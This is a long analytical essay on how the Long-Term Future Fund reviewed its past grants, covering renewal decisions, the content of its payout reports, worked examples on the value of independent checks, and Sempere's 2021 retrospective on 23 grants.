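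A later reviewer would need to know what the evaluator thought the grant's chances of success were at the time. In the discussion of *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, someone at the fund guessed that managers made explicit back-of-the-envelope estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. For the rest, a reviewer would need to use any notes and scores the managers kept, or what the managers remembered after learning how the grant turned out.

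## How a request for renewal is decided

The Long-Term Future Fund learned from past grants mainly by looking at them closely when the same people applied again. The manager who answered the 2019 question about follow-up, almost certainly Habryka, gave two reasons. He expected many grantees to reapply, so the managers would end up examining a good share of their past grants. He also thought any manager would be more likely to evaluate a grant well when the evaluation would decide whether somebody got more money.

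The fund still followed this practice at the end of 2020, when its managers described it in a Long-Term Future Fund question-and-answer session (2020). The practice left out grantees who achieved little and moved on, as well as those who did so well that an employer hired them or a larger funder took over. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who was then a fund manager, said in the session that many grants to individuals paid for a career change or a one-off project, so he expected most grants not to be renewals. Habryka seems to have hoped for wider coverage.

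Suppose that 40 of 100 grants produce little, and that 10 of those 40 grantees reapply, along with 40 of the other 60. The managers would examine the 50 grants held by those who reapplied and find that 20% had produced little, when the true rate was 40%. If the most successful grantees also tended not to reapply, the managers would undercount successes too. They looked back informally at grants that had been controversial or seemed especially good or bad, but this only works for grants they have heard something about.

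### What the managers knew when they renewed

Some renewals came too soon to be based on results. In April 2019 the fund gave $50,000 to Ought, a non-profit trying to put ideas from AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) to practical use. It had also funded Ought in the previous round, in November 2018. The managers wrote that their reasoning was largely the same as before, and that Ought got almost all its money from two sources and wanted more. They mentioned no results from the first grant. This is understandable, since a research organisation may have little to show after a few months, but the fund probably learned very little about its first decision from making the second.

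The AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to work on research projects, is a better test of the 2019 plan. It received three grants that year. In April, Habryka wrote that he would want to engage with the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal. He didn't expect them to apply again for at least six months, but they applied in the next round, and he didn't have time for the conversation he had planned.

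In the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 report, he still recommended $41,000, but said he was less certain about this grant than any other he had recommended, mainly because he had little evidence of how the last two camps had gone. He could see that everyone at the second camp had produced something, such as a write-up or code, but no alignment researcher seemed to have commented on any of it. After signing off on the grant, he discovered that some of the feedback was about a different event with some of the same organisers. He wrote that he wouldn't fund another camp without spending significantly more time investigating.

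By November he had contacted more past participants, and their replies were quite positive overall. The fund then paid $29,000 for a camp in Toronto. Habryka's report on that round, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2020), described the reasoning as mostly the same as before. So at least part of the promised check happened, but one grant later than promised. The August decision mattered too, but a busy volunteer had no extra time for it.

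Robert Miles's renewal had much better evidence behind it. The fund gave him $39,000 in April 2019, when his YouTube videos averaged about 20,000 views. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report, the average had since roughly quintupled, and the fund gave him another $60,000. Habryka wouldn't have been surprised if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the previous year had done so through Miles's channel. The 15% figure was a guess, but anyone could look up the view counts, so the case didn't depend on Miles's own account of his work. The remaining doubt was whether reaching more viewers did good, since Habryka put at least a 5% probability on the field's growth being bad at that time.

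The fund gave Miles another grant, of $121,575, in the third quarter of 2023 for a year of making videos and podcasts and building a community for newcomers. The public entry for that grant is a 20-word description of the plan, so an outsider can't tell how much the earlier results affected the decision.

Joe Collman, who was studying how debates between AI systems might help people supervise them, first received $10,000 and then $25,000 in September 2020. Gleave generally set a fairly high bar for independent research because he thought most people were more productive in an organisation. He was persuaded partly by good feedback and partly by Collman's new collaboration with a researcher at OpenAI. The collaboration is useful evidence because an established researcher had chosen to spend time on the work.

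A short first grant can make the second decision easier. In August 2019 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg received $13,500 to spend three months finding out whether she could write a novel about existential risk. Her application had mentioned a detailed outline and several finished chapters. When she applied again in November, she sent drafts, and the fund gave her another $20,000. This worked much like a staged payment, but the managers didn't have to write a milestone into an agreement. The first grant ended, and they could use her drafts to decide again. The disadvantage is that a grantee has to start applying for more money almost as soon as the work begins.

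One grant was renewed before there were any results to assess. The Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning, a camp for students, had received $26,300 but postponed because of the pandemic. In its November 2020 report, the Long-Term Future Fund announced a further $32,660 for a later group of students, although the postponed camp had not yet taken place. Habryka wrote that his assessment was mostly the same, apart from a few more positive references. There may have been good reasons to let the organisers plan ahead, but a renewal like this shouldn't count as a successful check on the earlier grant.

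### What an independent check is worth

References and testimonials appear in most of these decisions. They are quick to collect, but how much they should change a grantmaker's mind depends on how often people with weak projects can get them too. If nearly every grantee can find a colleague to praise them, a good reference is almost no evidence that a project is strong. Under Bayes' rule, the grantmaker multiplies the prior odds that the project is strong by how often strong projects get such a reference, divided by how often weak ones do.

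A hypothetical fund has 100 grantees asking for renewal, 50 with strong projects and 50 with weak ones. The grantees' own reports look good for 90% of the strong projects and 60% of the weak ones. A good report therefore multiplies the odds that a project is strong by 1.5, raising the probability from 50% to 60%. In this example, an independent check of the work itself looks good for 90% of strong projects but only 20% of weak ones. A good result on that check multiplies the odds by 4.5, raising the probability from 50% to 82%. The fund renews every grant that looks good, at $40,000 each.

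| Evidence used | Strong projects renewed | Weak projects renewed | Share of renewals that are strong | Money spent on weak projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grantee's own report | 45 | 30 | 60% | $1,200,000 |
| An independent check | 45 | 10 | 82% | $400,000 |

The check redirects $800,000 from weak projects to other uses. With 100 applicants, it pays for itself if it costs less than $8,000 per applicant.

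The calculation assumes that a grant to a weak project is worth nothing and that the redirected money does as much good as a grant to a strong project. Both assumptions favour the check. If half of the redirected money went to other weak projects, the break-even cost would fall to $4,000. If, in addition, weak projects were worth half as much as strong ones, it would fall to $2,000.

Even $2,000 is more than a small check would cost. At the salaries that the fund advertised for a full-time chair in 2023, four hours of work would cost about $270 to $530, and ten hours about $670 to $1,330. The accuracy of the check is more doubtful. Nobody has measured how often four hours of investigation can tell a weak research project from a strong one, and the check may be much less reliable than in this example. If it still passed 50% of weak projects, it would stop only five bad renewals instead of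 20, and the break-even cost would be $2,000 even on the original assumptions.

A check can also lead a fund to reject strong projects. The simple calculation counts no loss when this happens, because it assumes the money goes to something equally good. But in hits-based giving, a few projects may account for most of the value, and one of them might have no equally good replacement. Refusing Miles in 2020 because of a careless check could have done far more harm than renewing several mediocre grants. A fund should therefore probably respond to a bad result by looking further or talking to the grantee, at least when the project once looked exceptional.

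Self-reports also vary widely in quality. The Long-Term Future Fund's March 2024 payout report described a student's progress report, which listed several new publications and offers from four of the six PhD programmes he had applied to. He had also graduated early and wouldn't need the whole grant. A fund manager could confirm the publications in a few minutes and the offers with one email. A report full of such claims can be nearly as informative as an independent check, though neither can easily show what the student would have achieved without the grant. The six-monthly progress reports would have been more useful at renewal if the fund had asked every grantee for results like these.

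### How often the fund refused

The fund doesn't appear to have published what share of renewal requests it approved. It also seems never to have said publicly that it refused a named grantee's renewal because the earlier work was poor.

The four reports discussed above, from August and November 2019 and September and November 2020, list 51 grants. At least ten of these went to people or projects the fund had paid before, and eight of the ten continued the same project. If the same share of the 263 grants from 2022–23 were renewals, there would have been about 52, and spending four hours on each would have taken about 210 hours. That is 9% of the managers' time by the earlier estimate, and a fifth of the time needed to follow up on every grant. Reviewing requests that were refused would add to the total.

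But those ten renewals could have come from 11 requests or from 50. If there were 11 requests, the detailed evaluations hardly ever changed a decision, either because the grantees were very good or because the managers found it hard to refuse. If there were 50, the managers were strict, and many grantees who failed to impress them do not appear in the public record. Without the number of requests, an outsider can't tell whether evaluation at reapplication kept money away from weak projects.

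A grantee's absence from later reports doesn't show whether the fund refused a renewal request. In April 2019, Habryka wrote that he was unlikely to recommend another six months of funding for one grantee unless there was an exciting new project. The four later reports don't list that grantee as a recipient. The fund may have refused a request, or the grantee may have read the warning and never made one.

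The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* is the closest the managers came to publishing refusals. It lists lightly fictionalised applications that they had narrowly accepted or rejected. One was for $60,000 to continue six months of independent AI safety research. Its description covers the applicant's publications, but not what any earlier grant produced or whether the fund had made one. The managers didn't say which applications they had rejected, and one reader complained about this.

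A fund can also stop supporting a project that is going well. One fund gave $10,000 and then $20,000 to Roam Research, the maker of a note-taking program, and said with the second grant that it didn't plan to give more. Habryka explained that Roam could very likely raise money from investors, and it did so soon afterwards. The grants stopped because Roam had good prospects of other funding, so their end shouldn't be counted as a failure.

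### What makes refusal hard

A grantee who lives on a grant may lose their income if the fund refuses to renew it. In the 2020 session, one reader asked what grantees did when their money ran out. Gleave replied that the fund sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, but had no systematic programme for finding further support. Habryka was also worried about this. A manager who knows this will probably hesitate to refuse, especially if the grantee worked hard. But the applicant who would otherwise have received the money also needs an income, and the manager may never have met them.

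Knowing the applicant personally probably makes this imbalance worse. In the comments on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Kagan criticised managers for relying on personal networks to choose whom to fund, and those networks still exist when a grantee applies for renewal. In April 2019, when the fund recommended $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, Habryka disclosed that he was technically employed by the Center. He said he felt no pressure to hold back criticism of the organisation, but was slightly more hesitant to speak harshly of individuals there because he worked one floor away from them.

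Managers can step aside in such cases. In September 2020, Gleave and Bergal each recused themselves from a decision about an organisation where they worked or studied, and EA Funds was planning stricter rules on grants to managers' acquaintances. Stepping aside is harder when the conflict is a friendship, because in a small field almost everyone qualified to judge a project may know the person running it. A reader commenting on EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* predicted that many recipients of the fund's remaining money would be friends or former colleagues of the people distributing it.

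A manager who has publicly explained why a grant is a good idea may also find it awkward to refuse the next one. No manager has said so publicly, and Habryka's habit of publishing his doubts along with his reasons would have made refusing easier, because a grantee who has been told what the next decision depends on has less reason to feel betrayed by a refusal. He had warned the AI Safety Camp about what he would want to know next time. For the Center for Applied Rationality, he had listed the possible outcomes in advance, including one in which the fund gave it no more money. After investigating further, he recommended the same amount again, though the fund didn't pay it.

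Such warnings were informal. Bergal said in the 2020 session that managers had sometimes written down what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea, but had no formal process for doing so. When the fund made a grant to a British group that helps civil servants do more good, it wrote only that it would hope for a more developed evaluation of the group's impact before a renewal. That is better than nothing, but it is vague enough that the fund would find it hard to tell the group later that it had fallen short.

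Fixed terms make it easier to refuse a renewal. Gleave pointed out that employers avoid risky hires partly because firing people is bad for morale, whereas a funder can pay someone for a limited period and see how it goes. Competition also makes refusal easier. The fund's managers turned down most applicants, so they were used to saying no. When many good new applications are waiting, a manager can see more clearly which of them a weak renewal would displace.

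### When the funding bar moves

A fund may refuse a renewal for reasons unrelated to the earlier grant's results. Suppose a project is expected to do good worth twice its cost. It qualifies when the fund requires 1.5 times the cost, but not a year later, when money is short and the fund requires three times, even if the grantee did everything the fund had hoped for. If another project's estimated value falls from four times its cost to just its cost after a disappointing year, it fails under either requirement. Both grantees get the same rejection email, but only the second rejection is a reason to think less of the original grant.

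In 2023, a manager commenting on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* said that the fund had put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its current bar on hold because it didn't know how much money it would have. Some applicants hadn't been told. One had emailed twice in four months without getting a reply, and a manager apologised for missing the emails. Another applicant to the fund waited so long for a decision that the project ran out of money, and learned only afterwards that a weaker application would already have been rejected. The managers didn't say how many of the delayed applications were renewals, but a grantee waiting for a renewal could easily have concluded that the fund was unhappy with their work.

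Gleave's remark that the bar for renewals "does tend to be higher" probably refers to a change in the evidence, not a separate standard. A new applicant might have a 10% chance of producing something worth $1 million, so a $40,000 grant looks excellent because its expected value is $100,000. If a year of work shows no sign of success, the chance might fall to 3%. The expected value is then only $30,000, and the project no longer meets the same bar. The first grant also gave the funder information about whether the person was suited to the work, and a second grant usually gives less.

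A fund could keep the two kinds of refusal apart by recording with each decision whether it would have renewed the grant under the bar it used for the original award. This would take a minute or two, since the manager has just compared the old plan with the results. The record would help the grantee decide whether to try another funder or rethink the project, and a later reviewer could use it to list the grants that had disappointed the people who chose them.

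The fund closed in August 2026, so many grantees whose grants end later will have to apply to another funder instead of the managers who first chose them. EA Funds said that the managers would still consider applications already submitted, but didn't want to lower their bar significantly to spend the remaining money. The managers had also passed most of those applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' permission.

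## What the Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports show

Most of the public evidence about the fund's judgment is in its payout reports. The fund wrote three for 2019, each covering one application round. By 2023 a single report covered 16 months of grants, and the oldest were about 18 months old when it came out. The report for May 2023 to March 2024 appears to have been the last.

### From long explanations to single lines

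In April 2019 the managers explained all 21 of their grants, plus two that private donors ended up funding. Each entry on the EA Funds page gives the amount, a one-sentence description of the project and, usually, the reasoning of the manager who most favored it. Some entries are a few sentences long and others are pages long, depending on how much time the manager had. Habryka wrote that he had tried to give the arguments that persuaded him, even when others were easier to defend in public. He also disclosed that he shared a group house with the recipient of a $20,000 grant.

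The managers were too busy to repeat this for the November round. Habryka wrote a short paragraph or two on most of the 15 grants in that round's Long-Term Future Fund report, and planned to add longer explanations within a few weeks.

Long entries returned in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), which covers 27 grants. Entries were shorter again in the December 2021 report, which came out in 2022 and covers grants paid in the second half of 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported on 34 grantees and left out two at their request. Bergal attributed the shorter entries to the growing number of grants and the managers' limited time. About a third of the listed grants have only one line, and not all of these are small. A $121,672 grant for a PhD has one line, while a $3,200 grant to test a forecasting course has two short paragraphs.

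The next report, *April 2023*, covered nearly ten times as many grants. In it, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explained 15 decisions and listed the other public grants in a table. A year later, in *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explained six decisions. Zhang had picked grants that seemed interesting and warned that they were probably unrepresentative.

| Report | Grants | Total | Decisions explained | Conflicts of interest | Results of past grants |
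|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 21 | $875,150 | All | Disclosed for two grants | One brief remark |
| November 2019 | 15 | $471,000 | All, briefly | None noted | Brief remarks on four |
| May 2021 | 27 | $1,650,795 | All | Managers stepped aside on five | Assessments of several renewed grants |
| December 2021 | 34 | $2,081,577 | About two-thirds of those listed | None noted | One finished study and a few remarks |
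| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | 15 | None noted | Comments on a few |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5,363,105 | 6 | None noted | Outcomes of two, remarks on others |

Where the table has "none noted", there may have been no conflicts, or nobody may have mentioned them.

The last two reports cover 468 grants. Sixty-five grantees asked the fund not to report on them publicly, and the managers explained 21 decisions. The other 380 or so grants, about four in five, have a one-line description and no reasons. About 120 of these descriptions, all from the final report's period, appear only in the public database. The descriptions of all public grants made from April 2024 until the fund closed also seem to appear only there. The six reports in the table cover 565 grants, and the reports from August 2019, September 2020 and November 2020 cover another 36. These nine reports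 don't cover about 220 of the fund's roughly 820 grants. Some of those 220 date from before 2019, so fewer than that were made after March 2024.

EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants that its funds made between 2017 and 2025. Anyone can filter them by fund, date, grantee or size, or download the whole list. Each entry briefly describes the project but doesn't give the reasons for the grant or its results. This is enough to start an investigation like Nicolae's of the Lone Pine Games grant in *Review of past grants*.

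A single line can also leave basic facts unclear. The April 2023 report has two entries for one person's work on the regulation of prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The long entry describes a $71,000 stipend for consultation and recommendations, while the table lists $138,000 to lobby the regulator and legalise the markets. An outsider can't tell whether these were two grants or one grant whose terms changed.

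### Turning a reason into a prediction

An outsider can test a manager's reasoning only if it implies something that might turn out to be false. The fund's 2021 grant of $71,500 to the economist Anton Korinek is a good candidate for such a test. He wanted to turn his graduate course on the economics of transformative AI (AI that changes the economy drastically) into a free online course. Bergal hoped it would interest talented economists in AI's long-term effects. Korinek aimed for 50 students to complete the first run that autumn. Bergal thought even 50 would probably be too few to include anyone who became really excited, but she expected the course to run again.

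With made-up probabilities, Bergal could have written:

- 70% that at least 50 students complete the course by 31 December 2021.
- 20% that by the end of 2024, at least three former students are working on the economics of transformative AI and credit the course.

The first prediction is about whether Korinek delivered, which one email to him would establish. The second is about Bergal's reason for making the grant, which would take a short survey of former students to check. A single result would be weak evidence about Bergal's judgment. But suppose a manager gave each of 30 unrelated grants a 20% chance of success. If those forecasts were accurate, about six grants should succeed, and there would be only about a 1% chance that one or none did.

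Only one entry in the six reports seems to give both a probability and a deadline for what a grantee will do. In May 2021, Gleave renewed a grant to a PhD student whose research so far had little to do with the long-term future. He saw a roughly 25% chance that the student wouldn't change direction within three years, and wrote that in that case he would regret the grant. The three years ended in 2024, but the student is anonymous, so hardly anyone outside the fund can check what happened.

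Most reasons for grants in the reports are about the applicant's ability. In April 2019 the fund manager Alex Zhu recommended three researchers for $30,000 each because he found their research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. Later events couldn't prove these reasons wrong, but Zhu added that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would assess the quality of the work. He gave no date or standard for this assessment, and the November 2019 and May 2021 reports don't mention it.

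The managers also wanted grantees to be free to change their plans. Habryka wrote in 2019 that his hopes for how grantees would spend the money were in no way restrictions. In 2021 he recommended $80,000 for a group studying how different risks from AI fit together. His best guess was that the grant would give some promising researchers more time and resources to think, which would happen almost as soon as the fund paid the grant.

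Logan Smith's grants are a good argument for this freedom to change projects. His $40,000 stipend was for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but the results Zhang admired came from his team's work on sparse autoencoders. A reviewer who checked only for the tools might have recorded a failure. When a fund backs a person, it might do better to predict that established researchers will build on something the person publishes within two years. That prediction allows for a change of project and could still turn out false.

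The fund's managers scored grants but rarely published the individual scores. In the April 2023 report, Bergal used these scores to calculate that 28% of the grants from earlier in 2022 would have missed the higher funding bar adopted at the end of that year. Publishing the scores would have taken the managers almost no time, and outsiders could have checked whether high-scoring grants turned out better, though a low score might have embarrassed a grantee.

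### What the reports contain about results

A reader of a payout report learns why the managers gave the money but usually not what came of it, which is the reports' main limitation. They contain some results, mostly because a grantee applied again or the report came out late.

The fullest assessment is of Tegan McCaslin's research on AI forecasting. When the fund gave her a third grant in May 2021, the fund manager Daniel Eth reviewed a report and a draft from the first two grants. Eth thought the questions were important and neglected and that her work deserved more attention than it had received, but that both pieces relied on very few data points. In the November 2019 report, Habryka had written that McCaslin planned to publish her comparison of evolution and deep learning soon. More than a year later, what seems to be the same research was still a draft, and Eth didn't mention the apparent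 delay.

Habryka also looked more closely at the AI Safety Camp in May 2021, surveying some past participants before recommending $85,000 for it. He remained worried that participants got too little mentorship. But some reported very substantial benefits, and none thought the camp had been much worse than what they would have done otherwise. This is better evidence than testimonials supplied by the organisers, though Habryka also talked to alumni who had since done promising work, and they were more likely to be positive.

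The database has only a short description of Robert Miles's $121,575 grant, but the March 2024 report explains how his earlier results affected the decision. Zhang wrote that the fund had been consistently happy with Miles's progress and that a typical video now drew 100,000 to 200,000 views. Zhang also wrote that Miles's other projects seemed less successful and that Miles had gone about a year without a new video before releasing a long one.

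Late publication gave managers time to see how some grants were going. In early 2022 the fund gave $200,000 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. Zhang felt shaky about the grant at first, then very good about it, but by June 2023 was more confused about its value. The team was doing at least as well as expected, but money had become much scarcer. Zhang was also still unsure how happy to be, in hindsight, with the prediction-market regulation grant. These candid assessments would have been easier to make if Zhang had written down at the start what a good result would look like.

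Writing a report can prompt some follow-up. Parikh wrote that he hadn't yet reviewed what came of a $72,827 workshop in Japan run by the AI safety company Conjecture. He then added in an update that Conjecture had sent him a retrospective and told him that some of the Japanese attendees were thinking of starting an alignment organisation. Conjecture may have seen a draft of the entry, since the managers normally showed entries to grantees before publication.

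The March 2024 report has a line headed "Outcomes" for two grants. One was a $40,000 grant to turn finished research on steering language models into conference papers. Zhang reported that two preprints were available but, as far as Zhang knew, no conference or journal had published them. Zhang could report this outcome in one sentence because the grant's stated purpose was to produce papers.

Of the 468 grants in the last two reports, about ten have even a sentence on results.

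### The list of outstanding grants

The fund's web page also had a list headed "Featured grants with outstanding outcomes". A copy on the grants-search site Granted AI contains four grants, which funded Smith's stipend, a year of Miles's videos, the start-up costs of an organisation that assesses cybersecurity and alignment risks, and a research paper about access to computing power.

All four grants may have been excellent, but a reader can't work out a success rate without knowing how many grants the managers considered for the list and what they counted as outstanding. Even a grantmaker with a 1% hit rate would have about eight hits among 820 grants, twice the number listed. To estimate the rate, the fund would have had to choose grants before looking at their results, perhaps 50 at random, and publish how each one turned out.

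The reports include the fund's acceptance rate. Excluding applications rejected at first glance, it was 54% in the second half of 2021 and 24% in the eleven months to March 2024. This is useful to applicants, but a lower acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean the fund chose better grants.

### What outsiders could do with the reports

The long reports still gave outsiders a lot of useful information, and a later review of the fund's 2018 and 2019 grants started from them. Readers could also correct mistakes and question the managers directly. In the comments on the November 2019 report, one reader noticed that a grant to a parliamentary group had the description of a fiction project. Another asked who was supposed to fund medium-sized organisations, since the fund mostly seemed to support very small projects. Habryka replied that the fund should usually support projects until larger funders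 could evaluate them.

Grantees sometimes added their own results. Peter Hartree, who had received $60,000 for six months of independent study and special projects, wrote under the December 2021 report that the money would last him 11 months. He listed what he had started and described a difficult winter in which his study had slowed to about a fifth of its earlier pace. The update took none of the managers' time, though a grantee with nothing to show would be less likely to volunteer one.

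The published doubts are especially valuable because readers can compare them with the same manager's later views. In April 2019, Habryka recommended $30,000 for Alexander Turner, who was studying how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka thought this research was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment, but he relied on the judgment of other researchers who were excited about it. Four years and several grants later, he still disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions, but wrote that Turner had produced more insight than he expected and that these were probably among the fund's best grants in recent years. This is one manager's opinion of grants he had recommended himself, but without the 2019 entry, nobody outside the fund could tell that he had changed his mind.

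### The Transformative AI Fund's quarterly reports

EA Funds has promised that its quarterly reports on the new fund will combine statistics on all grants, including those too private for the database, with explanations of a representative selection. A representative selection would be an improvement on the six grants Zhang chose, provided the staff don't choose grants for how good a story they make.

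The announcement is less clear about whether the reports will cover outcomes. EA Funds plans to break the grants down by cause area, grant size, "impact assessment" and more. An impact assessment could be a judgment of what a finished grant achieved, or a score staff give an application before funding it. The score seems more likely, because the explanations are meant to cover what the fund supported and why, and the announcement doesn't mention reporting grantees' results.

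Scores given at the time of the decision would still be worth publishing, because donors could later compare them with results. EA Funds could supply those results by including in each report a line on what came of every public grant from the same quarter a year earlier.

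## What retrospective reviews of the fund's grants found

There seems to be only one public review of how the Long-Term Future Fund's grants turned out. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, written in 2021 by Nuño Sempere, a researcher who didn't work for the fund, assessed the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Those grantees had had at least two years to produce something, and the fund's managers had published their reasons for choosing them. Ozzie Gooen suggested the review while he and Sempere were exploring whether effective altruism projects could get more evaluation.

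### Sempere's review of 23 grants

Sempere searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He mostly didn't contact anyone, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could learn without asking. He explained in the comments that he then judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose the managers gave for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

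| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. People had told him things about these projects without expecting him to evaluate them later.

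Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private to protect the grantees, but published two as examples. One was of Robert Miles's $39,000 grant from April 2019. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, or about 963,000 in all. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one grant a year. The $99,000 the fund had actually given Miles by then works out to about 10 cents a view. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the videos' success wasn't entirely due to the fund, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected. He was still unsure whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which matters more than the number of views.

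The other example was a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Sempere found the grant hard to evaluate because he isn't Russian, so he asked Matyuhin about it. Matyuhin said the grant had kept Kocherga alive until 2020, when it became financially independent. He said it had since moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere thought the case for Kocherga's impact was about the same as three years earlier and rated the grant as successful as expected.

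The evidence for the Miles grant is stronger because anyone can check view counts, while the Kocherga verdict depends mostly on the organiser's account. Both verdicts are mainly about whether the project did what it set out to do. Kocherga survived and kept running events, which was the grant's purpose, but Sempere had little new evidence about whether those events did any good.

### What the success rate was

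Eleven of the 23 evaluated grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% by number and 41% by money. Sempere described the result as "a 30 to 40% success rate" but didn't show how he got this figure. If he divided by all 28 grants, including the five he hadn't evaluated, he would have got 39% by number and 33% by money, both within his range.

The rate depends heavily on what happened to the grants that have no verdict.

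| Treatment of grants without a verdict | Success rate by number | Success rate by money |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out all 11 | 65% | 63% |
| Count the six unknowns as failures | 48% | 41% |
| Count the six unknowns as successes | 74% | 76% |
| Count the six unknowns and five exclusions as failures | 39% | 33% |
| Count the six unknowns and five exclusions as successes | 79% | 81% |

Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no trace online had probably failed. When he followed up on some grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. He therefore classified grants he lacked information about as unknown rather than failed. That seems right, but it leaves a range of 26 percentage points in the possible success rate, even for the 23 grants he evaluated. The unknown grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 against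 $30,000 for the other 17.

Someone inside the fund could have narrowed this range in an afternoon by emailing six people. Sempere suggested that such reviews could draw on the reports grantees already sent to the Centre for Effective Altruism. He was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had done a similar project.

The problem of excluded grants is harder to fix. In a small field, a reviewer who knows enough to judge the work will usually know some of the grantees, and those grantees may well be more successful than average because they are better connected. A second reviewer who didn't know them could have reviewed the five excluded grants.

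Sempere also noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. This suggests a rule of funding people after they have shown, unpaid, that they can do the work. Sempere said only that such a rule has tradeoffs. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing.

In the comments, he wrote that individuals had done better than organisations, though there were few organisations, and that grants for conferences and workshops had generally succeeded. He also noted that most people with a clear research direction had produced visible results, but warned that this pattern might be partly circular, because he may have judged a research plan to be vaguer after seeing it fail. These are reasonable guesses to test on later grants, but 17 verdicts divided among several types of grant are weak grounds for changing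 a fund's policy.

It is also unclear how well the review's findings apply to the later fund. An earlier group of managers chose the 23 grants that Sempere evaluated, which are about 3% of the more than 820 the fund eventually made. Even if the fund had kept choosing grants in the same way, 11 successes out of 17 would be consistent with a long-run success rate from about 41% to 83%.

### What a success rate says about total value

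Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought the fund probably wasn't taking enough risk, because so many of its grants had gone well.

A failed grant can be a reason to think better of a fund if the grants most likely to fail are also worth much more when they succeed. Suppose a cautious fund succeeds with 80% of its grants and each success is worth twice its cost, while a bold fund succeeds with 20% and each success is worth 20 times its cost. The cautious fund's average grant is worth 1.6 times its cost, and the bold fund's is worth four times. An observer who thinks a fund is equally likely to be either kind should become 80% confident that it is the bold one after seeing a single failure. The observer's estimate of the average grant's value then rises from 2.8 times its cost to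 about 3.5.

Sempere replied that this requires an unusual situation where grants are either safe and only slightly useful or a lottery between great success and nothing. He gave the example of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation whose work could be worth a little, an enormous amount or anything in between. Repeated failures would lower his estimate of such an organisation's chances of great success, and some modest successes would raise it. This seems closer to most of the fund's grants. A researcher who has written several useful papers is more likely to make a breakthrough than one who has written none.

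His categories also don't distinguish a grant that slightly exceeded modest hopes from one that changed the field, since both would count as more successful than expected. One reader wanted another category for grants that did extremely well, and suggested that Roam Research might belong in it. Another pointed out that the results were consistent with 99% of the impact coming from a single grant.

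A calculation with invented values shows how large the effect could be. Suppose grants that met expectations did good worth twice their cost, those that beat expectations did good worth five times their cost, and the rest did none. The 23 grants would then have done about $1.19 million worth of good, or 1.5 times their total cost. If Miles's grant had done good worth 100 times its cost instead of five, the total would be about $4.9 million, with his grant accounting for 80% of it, but the success rate would still be 48%.

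Six grants did better than expected and six did worse, which one reader took as a sign that the managers' expectations were well calibrated. But the even split suggests that Sempere was comparing the grants with what the grantees planned to do, not with their expected impact. Most of a hits-based funder's grants should fall short of their expected impact, as the risky grant in Open Philanthropy's illustration would nine times out of ten. A fund whose grantees mostly do what they planned has avoided one serious kind of failure, but the even split doesn't show whether the plans were any good.

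A review of 23 grants would probably have been too small to measure the hit rate anyway. If 5% of grants are hits, the chance that 23 grants include none is about 31% (0.95^23). At a 10% hit rate, the chance is still about 9%. A reviewer would need 59 grants to have a 95% chance of including at least one hit at the 5% rate, and several times as many to distinguish a good hit rate from a mediocre one.

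The fund's managers have named some candidates for hits. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal listed seven public grantees whose grants looked "great" in hindsight: Miles, SERI MATS, Manifold Markets, the podcast AXRP, a tournament for forecasting existential risks, and the researchers David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy. Only Miles is also among the fund's four featured grants with outstanding outcomes. The small overlap might mean that the fund had many good grants to choose from, or that people inside it disagreed about which were best.

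### The 2024 dispute about missing reviews

Nicolae's *Review of past grants*, which complained about the Lone Pine Games grant, also said that EA Funds had published payout reports but few accounts of what its grants had achieved. A commenter who had looked into this for a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism said that EA Funds had received about $50 million and made hundreds of grants without ever publishing an assessment of how any had turned out. The commenter said the same was true of two related programmes.

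Another reader replied by mentioning Sempere's evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund from a few years earlier. The first commenter hadn't known about it and was glad to see it, but still thought that about two dozen grants from one fund was very little. Critics should have mentioned this review, but Sempere didn't do it for EA Funds. The claim that EA Funds itself had published no such assessment was therefore still correct, apart from the scattered remarks on results in its payout reports.

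A member of EA Funds' staff, almost certainly Parikh, agreed that past grants should get more public evaluation. He said EA Funds had already commissioned some of this work but had been unhappy with the results. He was looking for a better solution and suspected it should be a priority for the next six months.

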